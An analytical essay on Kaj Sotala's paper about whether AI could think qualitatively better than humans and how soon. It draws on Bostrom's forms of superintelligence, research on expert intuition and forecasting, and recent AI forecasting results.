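# Kaj Sotala on whether AI could think better than humans, not only faster, and how soon

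## The question, Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence, and intelligence as prediction

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. The definition doesn't specify how the intellect does this. A machine might think much as a person does, but thousands of times faster. It might consist of many minds working together, like a very large and well-run research institute. Or it might think better, and solve problems that people would not solve no matter how many tried or how long they took.

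In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (*Physica Scripta*, 2017), Kaj Sotala asks how much more capable than humans AI can become, and how much time and how many resources it would need to acquire superhuman capability. The answers matter for planning. If AI could go from modest ability to overwhelming power before anyone reacted, society would need its precautions ready beforehand. Society would have more time to adjust if AI improved over many decades and never got far past the human level.

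Sotala wanted to base his answer on a precise theory of how minds acquire abilities, but AI research had none. He turned instead to psychologists' research on human experts and looked for where a machine could do what experts do with fewer constraints. He concludes that AI could improve substantially on human intelligence, and that nobody can rule out this happening fairly quickly.

Two drafts of the paper are public, and they differ in how they treat quality superintelligence. Sotala's 2016 preprint, from before peer review, goes straight from the introduction to the research on expertise. The revised manuscript, which he resubmitted to the journal after review, adds a section between the two, where he defines intelligence as an ability to predict and says which of Bostrom's forms of superintelligence the definition fits. The revision also softens the paper's conclusion about speed.

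### The argument from unpredictability

Sotala sets his questions against a sceptical argument he finds in a 2010 essay by Anderson and a 2016 review of Bostrom's book by Neil Lawrence, a machine-learning researcher. The sceptics argue that a mind is only as useful as its forecasts, because choosing well among actions requires foreseeing roughly where each would lead. They add that the resources needed for forecasting grow quickly.

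Predicting further ahead takes more computation. If events can go ten ways at every step, a forecaster who follows every branch has ten futures to examine after one step and a million after six. It also takes more exact measurements, because small errors in the starting data grow as the forecast runs on. If an error doubles every day, a forecast that stays usable for one more day needs starting data twice as exact, and ten more days need data about a thousand times as exact. Sotala's own example is weather forecasting, where forecasters have few observations compared with the number of ways the atmosphere can vary, and any initial imprecision grows.

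Everyone works with a simplified picture of the world, but simplifying introduces its own errors, and these accumulate too. Beyond some point in the future, according to a passage by Lawrence that the preprint quotes, "Further computational power doesn't help you in this instance, because uncertainty dominates." A superhuman intellect might therefore predict only slightly further ahead than a human one, and its practical advantage might be small.

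Sotala accepts that the limits are real, but replies that this does not show that humans are anywhere near them, or that a machine would need long to get from below the human level to above it. His reply is logically sound, but it gives no positive reason to think that there is much room above the human level, so he has to supply one in the rest of the paper. Lawrence himself expects the ceiling to be well above the human level, so the two sides disagree less about where humans stand than the framing implies. He mainly doubts that intelligence below that ceiling would be as unimaginable as Bostrom suggests.

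The exponential growth in the resources needed for prediction is also a weaker argument than it sounds. In the doubling example, a machine whose data are a million times as exact can predict about twenty days further ahead. How much that matters depends on the contest. Against a rival who can predict three days ahead, it would be decisive. The full exponential growth also applies only to a forecaster who tries to compute everything. A mind that finds a better simplification, and tracks the few things that matter, avoids part of it. Sotala's hopes for AI rest mostly on that kind of gain, so the difference between thinking better and thinking more is central to his case.

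### Bostrom's three forms

In his third chapter, Bostrom classifies superintelligence by the source of its advantage. A *speed superintelligence* can do everything a human intellect can, but several orders of magnitude faster. His standard example is a computer emulation of a human brain. At ten thousand times human speed, it would write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon, and at a million times, it would do a thousand years of intellectual work in a working day.

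A *collective superintelligence* consists of many smaller intellects whose joint performance, across many very general domains, far exceeds that of any existing cognitive system. Bostrom imagines an Earth with a million times the population and no better means of communication. If one person in ten billion is a Newton or an Einstein, that planet has 700,000 of them working at the same time. They might not achieve anything like 700,000 times as much as one would. In the comments on *Superintelligence 5*, a 2014 online reading group's summary of the chapter, one reader reports that, by his own counts, significant advances per scientist fell by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000. He blames the way science organises attention. Others reply that earlier scientists had already made the easy discoveries. The counts are informal and can't be used to tell which explanation is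 right, but under either one, output grows much more slowly than the number of scientists.

A *quality superintelligence* is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter in the quality of its thinking. This is the hardest of the forms to picture, since nobody has met a mind above the top of the human range, so Bostrom explains it by comparing humans with other animals. Some large animals, including elephants and whales, probably have brains with more raw computing power than human brains, and ants live in large, well-ordered societies. Yet none of these animals has complex language or makes elaborate long-term plans, and chimpanzees and dolphins make little progress with such things even with intensive training. Bostrom attributes the gap to particular features of human brain architecture. The intelligence of a quality superintelligence would be at least as superior to that of humans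 as human intelligence is to that of those animals.

Bostrom's other illustration is people who lack one specific ability. Someone with congenital amusia cannot hum or recognise a simple tune but thinks normally in most other respects, and some autistic people have striking difficulty with social understanding but function well elsewhere. Ordinary talents therefore depend on specialised circuitry as well as general processing power. Bostrom suggests that there are also talents no human has, because no human has the circuitry for them. A system with that circuitry could surpass humans in the quality of its thinking with no more computing power than a brain.

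Bostrom distinguishes what each form of superintelligence could do itself, its *direct reach*, from what it could do by first building something else, its *indirect reach*. All three have the same indirect reach, since any of them could in time develop the technology to create the others. In direct reach, a speed superintelligence suits long chains of steps that must be done in order, and a collective superintelligence suits work that divides into parts. A quality superintelligence is in some vague sense the most capable, because there may be problems whose parts are so interdependent that they can't be solved or checked one at a time. A loosely organised crowd might never solve such problems, but Bostrom thinks a quality superintelligence could, and perhaps a speed superintelligence too.

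That "perhaps" leaves the border between speed and quality unsettled, and the border between collectives and quality is unsettled too. Bostrom writes that as the members of a collective communicate and coordinate more closely, they may at some point amount to a single large mind, and the collective may become a quality superintelligence. He does not say how much integration this takes. *Superintelligence 5* also blurs the border between collectives and speed. It argues that one fast mind can do the parts of a task in turn, and so do at least as well as a comparable crowd. Groups benefit from their members' different knowledge and approaches, but a single fast mind could also vary its approach over time. If the argument holds, numbers and speed are both ways of getting more of the same thinking, while quality is separate.

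### From a general measure of intelligence to learning from little data

To say where his own account belongs, Sotala needs a definition of intelligence, and he takes one from the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter. In 2007 they gathered some seventy definitions from psychologists, dictionaries and AI researchers and condensed them into one: intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They also gave it a mathematical form:

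Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

On each turn, the agent chooses an action, and the environment returns an observation and a numerical reward. The agent, π, is a rule that determines its next action (or the odds of each action) from everything that has happened so far. The environment, μ, can be any that a computer program could run, as long as its rewards never add up to more than 1. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment. K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that produces the environment on some fixed reference computer, so it measures how complicated the environment is. The factor 2^(−K(μ)) gives simpler environments more weight, about a thousandth for one with a ten-bit program and about a millionth for one with a twenty-bit program. Σ adds up the weighted rewards over all such environments, and the total, Υ (the Greek letter upsilon), is the agent's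 intelligence.

Simple environments therefore count most, though an agent must do well across many environments to get a high score. The formula works as a definition but would make a poor test. Nobody can compute the score exactly, because no procedure finds the shortest program in every case. The weights also depend somewhat on the choice of reference computer.

Sotala reads the definition as a description of learning and prediction. The agent isn't told which environment it is in, so it has to work that out from its observations before it can know which actions bring reward. For example, an environment might have two levers, only one of which gives a reward, worth 1/2 on the first turn, 1/4 on the second, 1/8 on the third and so on. An agent that pulls the wrong lever once and then switches collects 1/2 in total, while one that fails ten times before switching collects about 0.001. Sotala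 therefore defines an agent as intelligent to the extent that it can learn, from as few observations as possible, which of its actions will bring the most reward. He then restates his first question as how much better than humans AI could become at using small amounts of data to learn which actions best further its goals.

The phrase about few observations is his interpretation of the formula, which has no term for the number of observations. A slow learner could still do well in an environment that gave all its rewards late. But his interpretation holds where early mistakes do harm, as they do for a firefighter or an investor.

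Computing time does not appear in the formula either. The environment stays the same until the agent moves, however long that takes. If the slow learner from the lever example ran a million times faster, it would still pull the wrong lever ten times and collect 0.001. Speed raises the score only if the environment is timed, meaning that it keeps changing while the agent thinks. A slow thinker then in effect does nothing for several turns, and a faster one scores higher. Most of life is timed to some degree, so the measure leaves out something that matters in practice, but leaving it out helps separate speed from quality.

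It also explains why Sotala writes that a mind superintelligent in this sense "would most likely fall under" quality superintelligence. He finds a common element in Bostrom's illustrations that Bostrom left implicit. The chimpanzee with human trainers, or the person with a specific deficit, has the same opportunities to observe and learn as anyone else but still performs worse. Both lack the ability to turn those observations into predictions about which actions will succeed. A mind that got more out of the same observations than people do would surpass them in the way that most people surpass the chimpanzee. The fit is good but imperfect, because Bostrom requires a quality superintelligence to be at least as fast as a human, while the Legg–Hutter measure would not penalize an agent for taking a hundred years over every move.

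*Critique of Superintelligence Part 1*, a 2018 essay from the Effective Altruism Forum, accuses Bostrom of shifting between different conceptions of intelligence: sometimes the ability to do most of what human minds do, sometimes a single quantity like IQ, and sometimes skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends. It argues that a machine with only the skill at prediction and planning would not obviously become good at science, language or manipulating people, which "clearly" take much more. Sotala avoids the shifting by committing to prediction from the outset, but his conception can then be criticized as too narrow. He can answer with Legg and Hutter's view that reasoning, planning and abstract thought all help people reach goals, so a measure of success across environments already includes them. In an environment that rewards persuasion, for example, an agent that can predict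 which sentence will persuade has the relevant skill. This answer works, but it makes "predicting which actions will succeed" so broad that it describes what an intelligent mind achieves without explaining how. Sotala's evidence for how a mind achieves it has to come from the human experts.

### Is quality only extreme speed?

There is a well-known reason to doubt that quality is a separate form of superintelligence. Alan Turing showed in 1936 how to break calculation into steps so simple that a clerk could follow them with pen and paper, and as far as anyone knows, every computation a machine can perform breaks down that way. Because an AI is a program, a patient person with enough paper could work through it by hand and arrive at every answer the AI gives. Bostrom acknowledges in an endnote that humans can in this sense solve every computable problem. It would seem to follow that a quality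 superintelligence differs from a human only in speed.

Following a program differs from having the ability the program provides. Someone who works through a chess program by hand will play at the program's strength but be no better at chess afterwards. He also needs somebody to give him the program. A person facing a new problem usually has no such program, and unlimited time is no use to someone who does not know which method to carry out. Mistakes in long hand calculations matter less, since the clerk can repeat steps and compare results until errors become rare.

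The objector can reply that with unlimited time the clerk could try every possible program in turn. This would work for some problems, such as finding a mathematical proof, because checking a proof is mechanical and the clerk would recognise a correct one. For a problem such as what to do about a burning house, many programs would fit everything observed so far but recommend different actions, and the clerk could learn which was right only by seeing what the fire does. The objection still has some force, because Hutter has described general learning procedures that would do extremely well with unlimited computing power, and a clerk with unlimited time could follow one of those.

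So the objection holds in principle, but it depends on the word "unlimited". A clerk who managed one elementary operation a second would need about thirty million years to reproduce one second of work by a computer that performs 10^15 a second. Bostrom's notion of quality concerns tasks that humans cannot accomplish in practice, so an equivalence that requires this much time does not count against it.

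Extra speed also shortens every task by the same factor, while a better method shortens some tasks enormously and others hardly at all. For example, one way of sorting a list of n items takes about n² steps, and a better one takes about n times the logarithm of n. The better method saves a factor of three for ten items and a factor of fifty thousand for a million. The factor keeps growing with the list, so no fixed increase in speed would make up for the worse method on every list. But timing a machine on a single list would not show whether it had a better method or faster hardware. The difference between quality and speed is real, but one observation will often fail to show which of them explains a machine's performance.

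Sotala mentions Bostrom's forms only in that one passage and does not sort the advantages he goes on to describe (larger simulations, parallel streams of attention, subtler pattern recognition, learning from less data), so the sorting here is an addition to his argument. An advantage counts as one of quality if the same mind, given the same observations, could not gain as much by being copied many times or run faster, with any realistic amount of extra time. Otherwise it is an advantage of speed or numbers. Copies that share everything they learn will be hard to classify, because at some degree of sharing Bostrom would stop counting them as many minds.

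## Expert intuition and pattern recognition

According to the psychologists Sotala draws on, experts build up *mental representations*, structures in memory that let them know what a situation means, what to expect and what to do. An expert usually sees what to do at once, while a novice has to reason through the options and often does badly anyway because he doesn't know which facts matter.

### How fire commanders decide

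Much of this account comes from research on firefighters. For *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, a study for the US Army, Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco (1988) interviewed 26 fire commanders with an average of 23 years' experience. They asked each about a difficult incident, usually from the past year, and reconstructed 156 moments at which the commander could have acted differently. The commanders compared options side by side in fewer than 12 per cent of these. In 127 of the 156, they recognised a familiar type of situation and took the action that went with it.

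Klein (1995), in *Naturalistic Decision Making and Wildland Firefighting*, recalls that the commanders said they never made decisions. One had taken his hoses into a burning house because spraying it from outside would have driven the fire deeper in. He knew the reason, but it had never occurred to him that he had another option.

The *recognition-primed decision model* describes how these commanders make decisions. If a commander recognizes the scene as a type he knows, such as a garage fire, he also knows which goals make sense, which cues to watch, what should happen next and how crews typically respond. In the simplest case, he immediately chooses the typical response. If events then contradict his expectations, he looks for a new explanation. If he doubts the response, he imagines carrying it out, then uses it, changes it or considers the next one that occurs to him. He takes the first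 option that will work rather than looking for the best one.

One lieutenant in the study led his crew into a house with what looked like an ordinary kitchen fire. The water they sprayed on it had much less effect than he expected. He backed off and tried again. The room was far too hot for a small kitchen fire, and strangely quiet for such heat. He had no idea what was happening, but he ordered everyone out, and within a minute the floor collapsed. The main fire was in a basement he hadn't known about.

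The lieutenant credited a sixth sense. Klein and colleagues infer that he was reacting to a mismatch between the heat, the noise and the effect of water, which had gone together in the fires he knew. Sotala accordingly defines intuition as an automatic comparison of the present situation with stored patterns of similar ones, leading to judgements the person can't always explain. The economist and psychologist Herbert Simon had already written that "intuition is nothing more and nothing less than recognition", a definition Kahneman and Klein endorse in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009). Simon and a colleague estimated that a chess master recognises 50,000 to 100,000 patterns, and so can find a good move without calculating every possibility.

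The interviews are better evidence of how intuition works than of how often it is right. The commanders relied on memory, and when they could not name an alternative to what they had done, the interviewers sometimes suggested one. People also retell hunches that saved a crew, so those are more likely to end up in a study than hunches that led an officer to pull his crew out of a structurally sound house needlessly.

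Experts who rely on recognition can also miss the best option. Another commander in the study had to rescue a woman hanging from the supports of a highway sign. He thought of a harness, imagined fitting it, saw that it would strain her back and rejected it. He also rejected a rescue strap, then settled on a ladder belt, all in under a minute. The belt was too big, and she slipped through it and fell, luckily into the arms of a crew on a ladder below. He realised only afterwards that he could have used a rope, which hadn't come to mind because fire crews no longer thought of ropes as rescue tools. A machine that searched its memory more thoroughly might have found the rope, but the commander might have found it too if he had had an hour to think.

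### When intuition deserves trust

Experience does not produce good intuition in every profession. In *Competence in experts*, Shanteau (1992) found good performance among weather forecasters, livestock judges, test pilots, chess masters and accountants, and poor performance among clinical psychologists, court judges, personnel selectors, intelligence analysts and stockbrokers. Nurses, physicians and auditors were on both lists because they did some parts of their work well and others badly. An auditor may be expert at checking accounts receivable and much worse at spotting fraud.

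Sotala attributes the split mainly to feedback. A weather forecaster does the same task every day and soon learns whether he was right, but an intelligence analyst gets a different problem each time and may never find out. Shanteau also used the split to explain why researchers disagreed about experts. Those who studied decisions had mostly looked at fields such as clinical psychology, while those who studied cognition had looked at fields such as physics.

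Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein came from opposite sides of that disagreement. Kahneman had spent much of his career showing how intuition goes wrong, and Klein had spent much of his showing how well it can work. They agreed that an intuition is trustworthy when two conditions are met. The environment must have high *validity*, meaning stable links between cues people can identify and the outcomes that follow. The person must also have had the chance to learn those links through long practice with quick, clear feedback. Confidence is a poor guide to accuracy, because mistaken intuitions can feel just as compelling as skilled ones.

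By this standard, firefighting and medicine have fairly high validity, while forecasting individual share prices or long-term politics has almost none. Poker is highly valid even though luck decides many hands, because good play still improves the odds. Feedback can also teach the wrong lesson. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who seemed able to tell which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands in between, so his predictions came true because he was infecting the patients himself.

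Brooke Macnamara, David Hambrick and Frederick Oswald found some statistical support for the role of predictability in a 2014 meta-analysis of 88 studies of practice and skill. Differences in practice accounted for 24 per cent of the variation in performance in highly predictable activities such as running, 12 per cent in moderately predictable ones such as fencing, and 4 per cent in unpredictable ones such as handling an aircraft emergency. The trend fits the theory, but even in the most predictable activities practice leaves three-quarters of the variation unexplained. Part of the remainder is measurement error, and part may be differences in how much people learn from the same practice, which matter more to Sotala's case than practice does.

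Stewart, Roebber and Bosart studied human forecasts of temperature and precipitation in *The Importance of the Task in Analyzing Expert Judgment* (1997) and found much larger differences between tasks than between forecasters. If that held everywhere, even a much better mind would gain little in a low-validity domain unless it could find cues that people can't.

### From an expert's cues to a machine's features

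Sotala argues that AI faces the same problem as human experts. Neither can work through every possibility, so both must learn which regularities to use. An expert learns the smallest set of cues needed to decide what to do. In older machine-learning systems, engineers chose the cues, or *features*, by hand. Deep learning systems find useful features themselves, and Sotala likens these to the expert's cues. He also sees a parallel in reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. It can learn to estimate how valuable different states of the world are and then act to bring about valuable ones, much as a diver learns how a good dive feels and aims for that feeling.

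In the 2016 preprint, Sotala saw "a strong reason" to expect roughly human-like representations in AI, because an expert's representations are in a sense the optimal solution to the problem. He is more cautious in the revised manuscript, where he expects some of them to be human-like but concedes that others may differ, and he calls the AI versions "models" to distinguish them from human representations. He argues that he can leave the more alien kinds aside because he needs to show only that human-like models would be enough for superhuman ability, and anything better would strengthen his case.

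That is a sensible way to argue, but it fits badly with his examples. A small set of cues is enough when a few strong ones determine the answer, as in many fires. But his examples of machines finding what people miss mostly involve many weak cues, where human-like models would do worst. So the claim that human-like models suffice has to depend on the other advantages he describes, such as larger simulations and faster learning.

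Sotala also assumes that a superintelligence would need such models, partly because there have been "no serious alternative accounts" of how expertise works. This is too strong, since Kahneman and Klein mention five accounts of how people decide in the field, which Raanan Lipshitz collected in 1993, and Klein's is one of them. Most of them, though, are about how people choose between actions, and could be true of someone who relies on stored patterns.

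The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus poses a more serious challenge to Sotala's account. He argued that experts respond to situations directly, without any mental representation of them. But he used artificial neural networks to illustrate how past experience could shape skill in this way. If he was right, Sotala has misdescribed expertise, but a trained network could still have it. Sotala also claims only that a superintelligence's abilities would depend "at least in part" on good models, which most of the rival accounts allow.

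### Predictable for whom?

Kahneman and Klein treat validity as a property of the environment. Sotala argues that it also depends on the abilities and technology of whoever is trying to predict. Weather forecasting was mostly guesswork until modern meteorological theory made it a much more valid field. The theory let forecasters identify cues that their predecessors couldn't, though the atmosphere itself was no more regular than before. A domain that seems unpredictable to people might therefore be predictable to a more capable mind.

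In *The Importance of the Task in Analyzing Expert Judgment*, human weather forecasters did better than an operational computer model and about as well as a simple statistical formula. AI has since taken weather forecasting further. In *Probabilistic Weather Forecasting with Machine Learning* (2025), Ilan Price and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested GenCast, a much more powerful learning system. They trained it on global weather records from 1979 to 2018, then compared its forecasts for 2019 with those of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, which runs a physical simulation many times from slightly different starting points.

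GenCast did better on 97.2 per cent of 1,320 measures, which covered different weather variables, altitudes and lead times. It produces a fifteen-day forecast in about eight minutes on one chip. Nobody programmed the laws of motion into it, but it still builds on meteorological theory, because physical models helped to fill the gaps between observations in the records it learned from.

Sotala suggests that the next domain to open up may be the behaviour of individual people, and cites studies of Facebook users. Michal Kosinski and colleagues found in 2013 that men who "liked" a page about being confused after waking up from naps were more likely to be heterosexual, a link no expert would have guessed. In 2015, Wu Youyou, Kosinski and David Stillwell compared a computer's and friends' judgements of people's personalities with those people's own answers to a personality questionnaire. The computer's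 judgements, which used only Likes, had a correlation of 0.56 with those answers, and the friends' judgements 0.49, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Spouses did slightly better than the computer, at 0.58. The friends filled in a much shorter questionnaire, which may have lowered their accuracy.

More recent work predicts people's behaviour rather than their answers to a questionnaire, which is closer to what Sotala had in mind. In *A Foundation Model to Predict and Capture Human Cognition* (2025), Marcel Binz and colleagues further trained a language model on data from 160 psychology experiments, in which about 60,000 people had made over ten million choices. They then tested the resulting model, Centaur, on participants whose choices it had not seen. Its average error score was 0.44, compared with 0.56 for models that psychologists had designed for particular experiments. This means that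 Centaur typically gave the choice a person made about a 64 per cent chance, while the psychologists' models gave it about 57 per cent. The improvement is real, but choosing between options in a laboratory is very different from deciding whether to leave a job, and the researchers compared Centaur with formulas rather than human judges.

Better pattern-finding doesn't help where there are no cues. If nothing an observer can measure is related to the outcome, the best forecast is the base rate, which is how often such outcomes happen. A superintelligence with a record of a billion fair coin tosses would predict the next one no better than a child. A high-speed camera might help by measuring the coin's speed and spin, but that gain would come from new observations. Share prices are hard to predict for a different reason. As Kahneman and Klein point out, if public information showed where a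 share price was heading, the price would already reflect it. A trader who found a cue that others had missed could profit from it, but only until they found it too.

### Better patterns, or more data read faster?

Why humans miss a pattern determines whether finding it is a gain in quality or in speed and numbers. Kahneman and Klein report that decades of comparisons of clinicians with simple formulas have produced no clear case of clinicians overlooking a strong cue that the formula used. With enough experience and quick feedback, people normally find strong cues. Yet in a meta-analysis of 136 such studies, the formulas did better in 63, the clinicians in 8, and neither in 65. Kahneman and Klein say this is because statistical methods are better at detecting weak cues and because a formula weighs them the same way every time.

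An experiment that Lewis Goldberg reported in 1970 shows how much consistency matters. He had 29 clinicians judge from personality tests whether patients were psychotic or neurotic, and fitted a formula to each clinician's judgements. On new cases, the formula was almost always more accurate than the clinician it was based on. It used no knowledge that the clinician lacked, but it was more consistent. It looks like many copies of one clinician could gain much the same advantage, since averaging their judgements would also cancel out the inconsistency.

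The Facebook result also looks like an advantage of speed and numbers. People invented the method, and a crude version of it needs only the average personality scores of the people who liked each page. Scoring 70,000 people with 200 Likes each on five traits would take 70 million additions. A clerk doing one a second would need a little over two years, and a thousand clerks would need less than a day.

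GenCast is harder to explain this way. In 1922 the mathematician Lewis Fry Richardson imagined 64,000 people calculating the weather by hand, fast enough to keep up with it. They could have applied known equations, but not GenCast's patterns, which nobody knew. Raw speed also doesn't explain GenCast's lead over the physical simulation, since it needs far less computation for each forecast. It seems to have found a better simplification of the weather, which would be a gain in quality, though in one narrow field.

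Evidence from people also suggests that pattern recognition can differ in quality. According to Kahneman and Klein, Bobby Fischer and Garry Kasparov recognised patterns on the chessboard that other grandmasters could not see on their own, but could follow once someone led them through. The other grandmasters were looking at the same board and also had years of serious play. An AI that surpassed Kasparov in this way, after no more experience than he had, would clearly have an advantage in quality. GenCast doesn't meet that standard, because it learned from forty years of global weather records, far more than any forecaster could study.

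## Simulation and the evidence from forecasting

When a situation matches nothing an expert has seen, he can't recognize what to do, so he has to simulate. He imagines how the situation might have arisen and what would follow from each action he could take. The lieutenant who ordered his crew out of the burning house had no time for this, but Sotala suggests that he might eventually have worked out that a basement fire explained the heat and the quiet. Simulation still depends on stored patterns, because the expert uses them to judge which factors matter and what effect each will have.

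In his 1999 book *Sources of Power*, Klein estimates that people's simulations tend to stop at about three causal factors and six transitions, or steps from one state of affairs to the next. He suspects the limit comes from working memory, which holds what a person is thinking about at the moment. A machine without that limit could take far more into account, and Sotala thinks this might make it a better forecaster.

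### Three factors and the Polish economy

Klein describes a professor, Andrzej, who forecast what would happen when Poland converted from socialism to a market economy. He followed three factors (inflation, unemployment and foreign exchange) through a few transitions. He reasoned that if the government had the courage to drop unproductive industries, job losses would begin in about six months, and unemployment would rise from under 1 per cent to perhaps 10 per cent. That would shock Poles and might force the government to give up on capitalism. Less sophisticated experts thought only of inflation and unemployment, couldn't build a simulation, and mostly followed their ideology.

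The professor was right about a lot, but unemployment rose more slowly than he expected because the government was less ruthless about closing plants than it had promised, and plants that made a profit overall kept their unproductive divisions running. Sotala argues that an explicit simulation makes such errors easier to correct. The professor could add the government's caution as a fourth factor, and his next forecast might be considerably better.

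This is a lot to infer from one forecast. The professor probably also knew more than the others about how the factors affect one another, so the third factor may not explain his success. A fourth factor would make the model fit what had already happened, but so would several others, and because Poland left socialism only once, we can't test which of them improves prediction.

Longer simulations also need more reliable steps. If each step has a 90 per cent chance of being right, a chain of six is right 53 per cent of the time and a chain of twenty only 12 per cent. A forecaster would need to get each step right about 97 per cent of the time to do as well over twenty steps as over six. Adding factors creates a similar problem, since three factors form three pairs that might interact and a hundred form 4,950. Some computer models already have tens of thousands of variables, but their builders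 have to know how the variables behave. Sotala accepts this and says that large simulations are not enough without learned patterns to put in them.

### The Good Judgment Project

Sotala's main evidence comes from the Good Judgment Project. The psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers and their colleagues entered it in a forecasting tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. Volunteers estimated the probability of events such as Robert Mugabe ceasing to be president of Zimbabwe by 30 September 2011. The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone or in teams, and with or without training in probability. After the first year, they put the most accurate 2 per cent, the "superforecasters", together in elite teams. Mellers and colleagues described the first two years in a 2014 paper.

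One superforecaster considered whether Saudi Arabia would agree to cut oil production in November 2014. The Saudis needed higher prices to pay for social spending, but they had large reserves and could live with low prices. They might also think cuts were futile, because they couldn't control American drilling or world demand. He answered "Feels no-ish, 80%", and the Saudis did not support the cuts.

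The project measured accuracy with the *Brier score*, where lower is better. For each possible answer, it takes the gap between the probability the forecaster gave and what happened (1 for the answer that came true, 0 for the other), squares it, and adds up the squares. The Saudi forecast put 80 per cent on "no" and 20 per cent on "yes", so it scores 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08. It would have scored 1.28 if the Saudis had supported the cuts. A forecast of 50 per cent on each answer scores 0.5 either way.

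Sotala takes most of his figures from *Superforecasting*, a 2015 book by Tetlock and Dan Gardner. At the end of the first year, the superforecasters scored 0.25 and the other participants 0.37. On yes-or-no questions, someone who always gave the right answer a 65 per cent chance would score about 0.25, and someone who always gave it 57 per cent would score about 0.37. Sotala takes the superforecasters' second-year score of 0.07, which corresponds to 81 per cent, from the paper by Mellers and colleagues. The superforecasters were also more accurate about events 300 days away than the others were about events 100 days away.

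Sotala adds that superforecasters outperformed professional intelligence analysts who could read classified data, but warns that this claim should be treated with caution. It comes from an unnamed project participant, who told a *Washington Post* editor that superforecasters had done about 30 per cent better than the average analyst. Tetlock believes the claim, and the intelligence agencies have neither confirmed nor denied it.

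### Why the superforecasters did better

Some superforecasters spent only a few hours a day on their forecasts and had many questions to answer. Sotala infers that they probably didn't weigh vastly more factors than everyone else. If so, considering modestly more factors can triple how far ahead a forecaster can predict, and a machine wouldn't need exponentially larger simulations to do much better than people.

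But nobody in this argument counted the factors, and the lead has other explanations. The organisers chose the superforecasters for having the best first-year scores, so some of that lead was luck. Their second-year score shows that much of it was skill, but by then they were also working with other excellent forecasters.

The questions had changed too, and a Brier score depends heavily on how hard the questions are. If nine questions in ten end with nothing changing, a forecaster who knows only that and says 90 per cent every time will average 0.18. If nineteen in twenty end that way, saying 95 per cent will average 0.095. On ForecastBench, a later benchmark that compares AI systems with superforecasters, the superforecasters scored 0.081, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*. ForecastBench scores run from 0 to 1, so this is equivalent to 0.162 on the scale Sotala uses, more than twice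 the 0.07 he cites. Harder questions could explain the higher score even if superforecasters got no worse. The fall from 0.25 to 0.07 is therefore poor evidence of how much they improved.

The comparison of 300 days with 100 may also make a moderate lead in accuracy look like a huge lead in foresight. If everyone's score worsens by only 0.05 for each extra hundred days, a forecaster who is better by 0.10 at every distance will be as accurate at 300 days as the others are at 100. Tetlock and Gardner report that accuracy falls towards chance for events three to five years away, and the project gives no evidence that anyone could triple the distance again. They argue, however, that the consequences of a shock can be foreseeable even when the shock is not. Superforecasters might have missed the attacks of 11 September 2001 but still judged correctly whether the Taliban would hand over Osama bin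 Laden.

Sotala's argument from precision is weaker. Superforecasters thought hard about whether a chance was 3 or 4 per cent, and their accuracy fell when Tetlock's team rounded their forecasts to the nearest 5 per cent. Sotala suggests that a machine that combined more considerations could make finer estimates and gain an advantage. But rounding moves a forecast by at most 2.5 percentage points, which adds at most 0.00125 to the expected Brier score even if the unrounded forecast is exactly right. Extra considerations can help a lot only when they change a forecast by a large amount.

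The results for teams are better evidence, because people were randomly assigned to them. With similar training, people in teams beat people working alone by 0.05 to 0.10 in the first year and by 0.02 to 0.08 in the second. Sotala thinks this understates what parallel work could achieve, because team members had to read much of the same material and could share what they learned only as fast as they could write and read.

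### Streams of attention

Sotala's proposal for a machine starts from how Bill Flack, another superforecaster, judged whether tests on Yasser Arafat's remains would find polonium. Flack first checked whether polonium would still be detectable after several years. Then he listed how it could have got there: Israel or Palestinian enemies might have poisoned Arafat, or someone might have contaminated the body later to frame Israel. For each route, he asked what would have to be true. Israel, for example, would have needed polonium, a way to deliver it and a willingness to take the risk.

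Listing the routes matters because each one adds to the total probability. If they had independent chances of 20, 10 and 5 per cent, the chance of at least one happening would be about 32 per cent, but a forecaster who considered only Israel would have said 20 per cent.

The work is slow, and a person who stops to study polonium may lose track of the main question or spend too long on a side issue. An AI could give each sub-question its own *stream of attention*, a line of thought that runs in parallel with the others and shares findings with them. The AI would use a main stream to keep track of the whole question, combine the findings and decide which streams deserved more effort.

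To show how the sharing might work, Sotala adapts LIDA, a computer model of the mind that draws on psychology and neuroscience. In each cycle, LIDA interprets what it senses, adds associations from memory and forms a picture of the current situation. Small programs called attention codelets then form coalitions that compete to direct attention to different parts of the picture. LIDA broadcasts the winning coalition's part to the rest of the system and chooses one action in response. In Sotala's version, every coalition that passes a threshold gets its own copy of the machinery for choosing and carrying out actions. On the Saudi question, one stream might investigate the kingdom's finances while another investigated oil prices. Each would add its findings to a common memory, which could change what the other noticed next. Sotala offers this as an illustration of how a mind could have several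 streams, and doesn't predict that AI will work this way.

He also cautions that adding RAM to a computer running a simulated brain wouldn't be enough to enlarge the brain's working memory, because human working memory isn't the same thing as RAM. The psychologists Nash Unsworth and Randall Engle suggested in 2007 that people's working memories may differ because some people are better at separating relevant from irrelevant information. If that is right, larger simulations would require better algorithms as well as more hardware, and Sotala hopes mathematical research could supply the algorithms.

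### AI forecasters in 2026

AI forecasting has improved greatly since Sotala wrote, most of all in the past year. The forecasting company Metaculus runs a seasonal Cup in which people and machines predict the same events. Booth's *British AI beats human experts in contest to predict future* (2025) reported that a British start-up's system, ManticAI, came eighth in the summer of 2025. A year later an AI won the Cup for the first time, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026).

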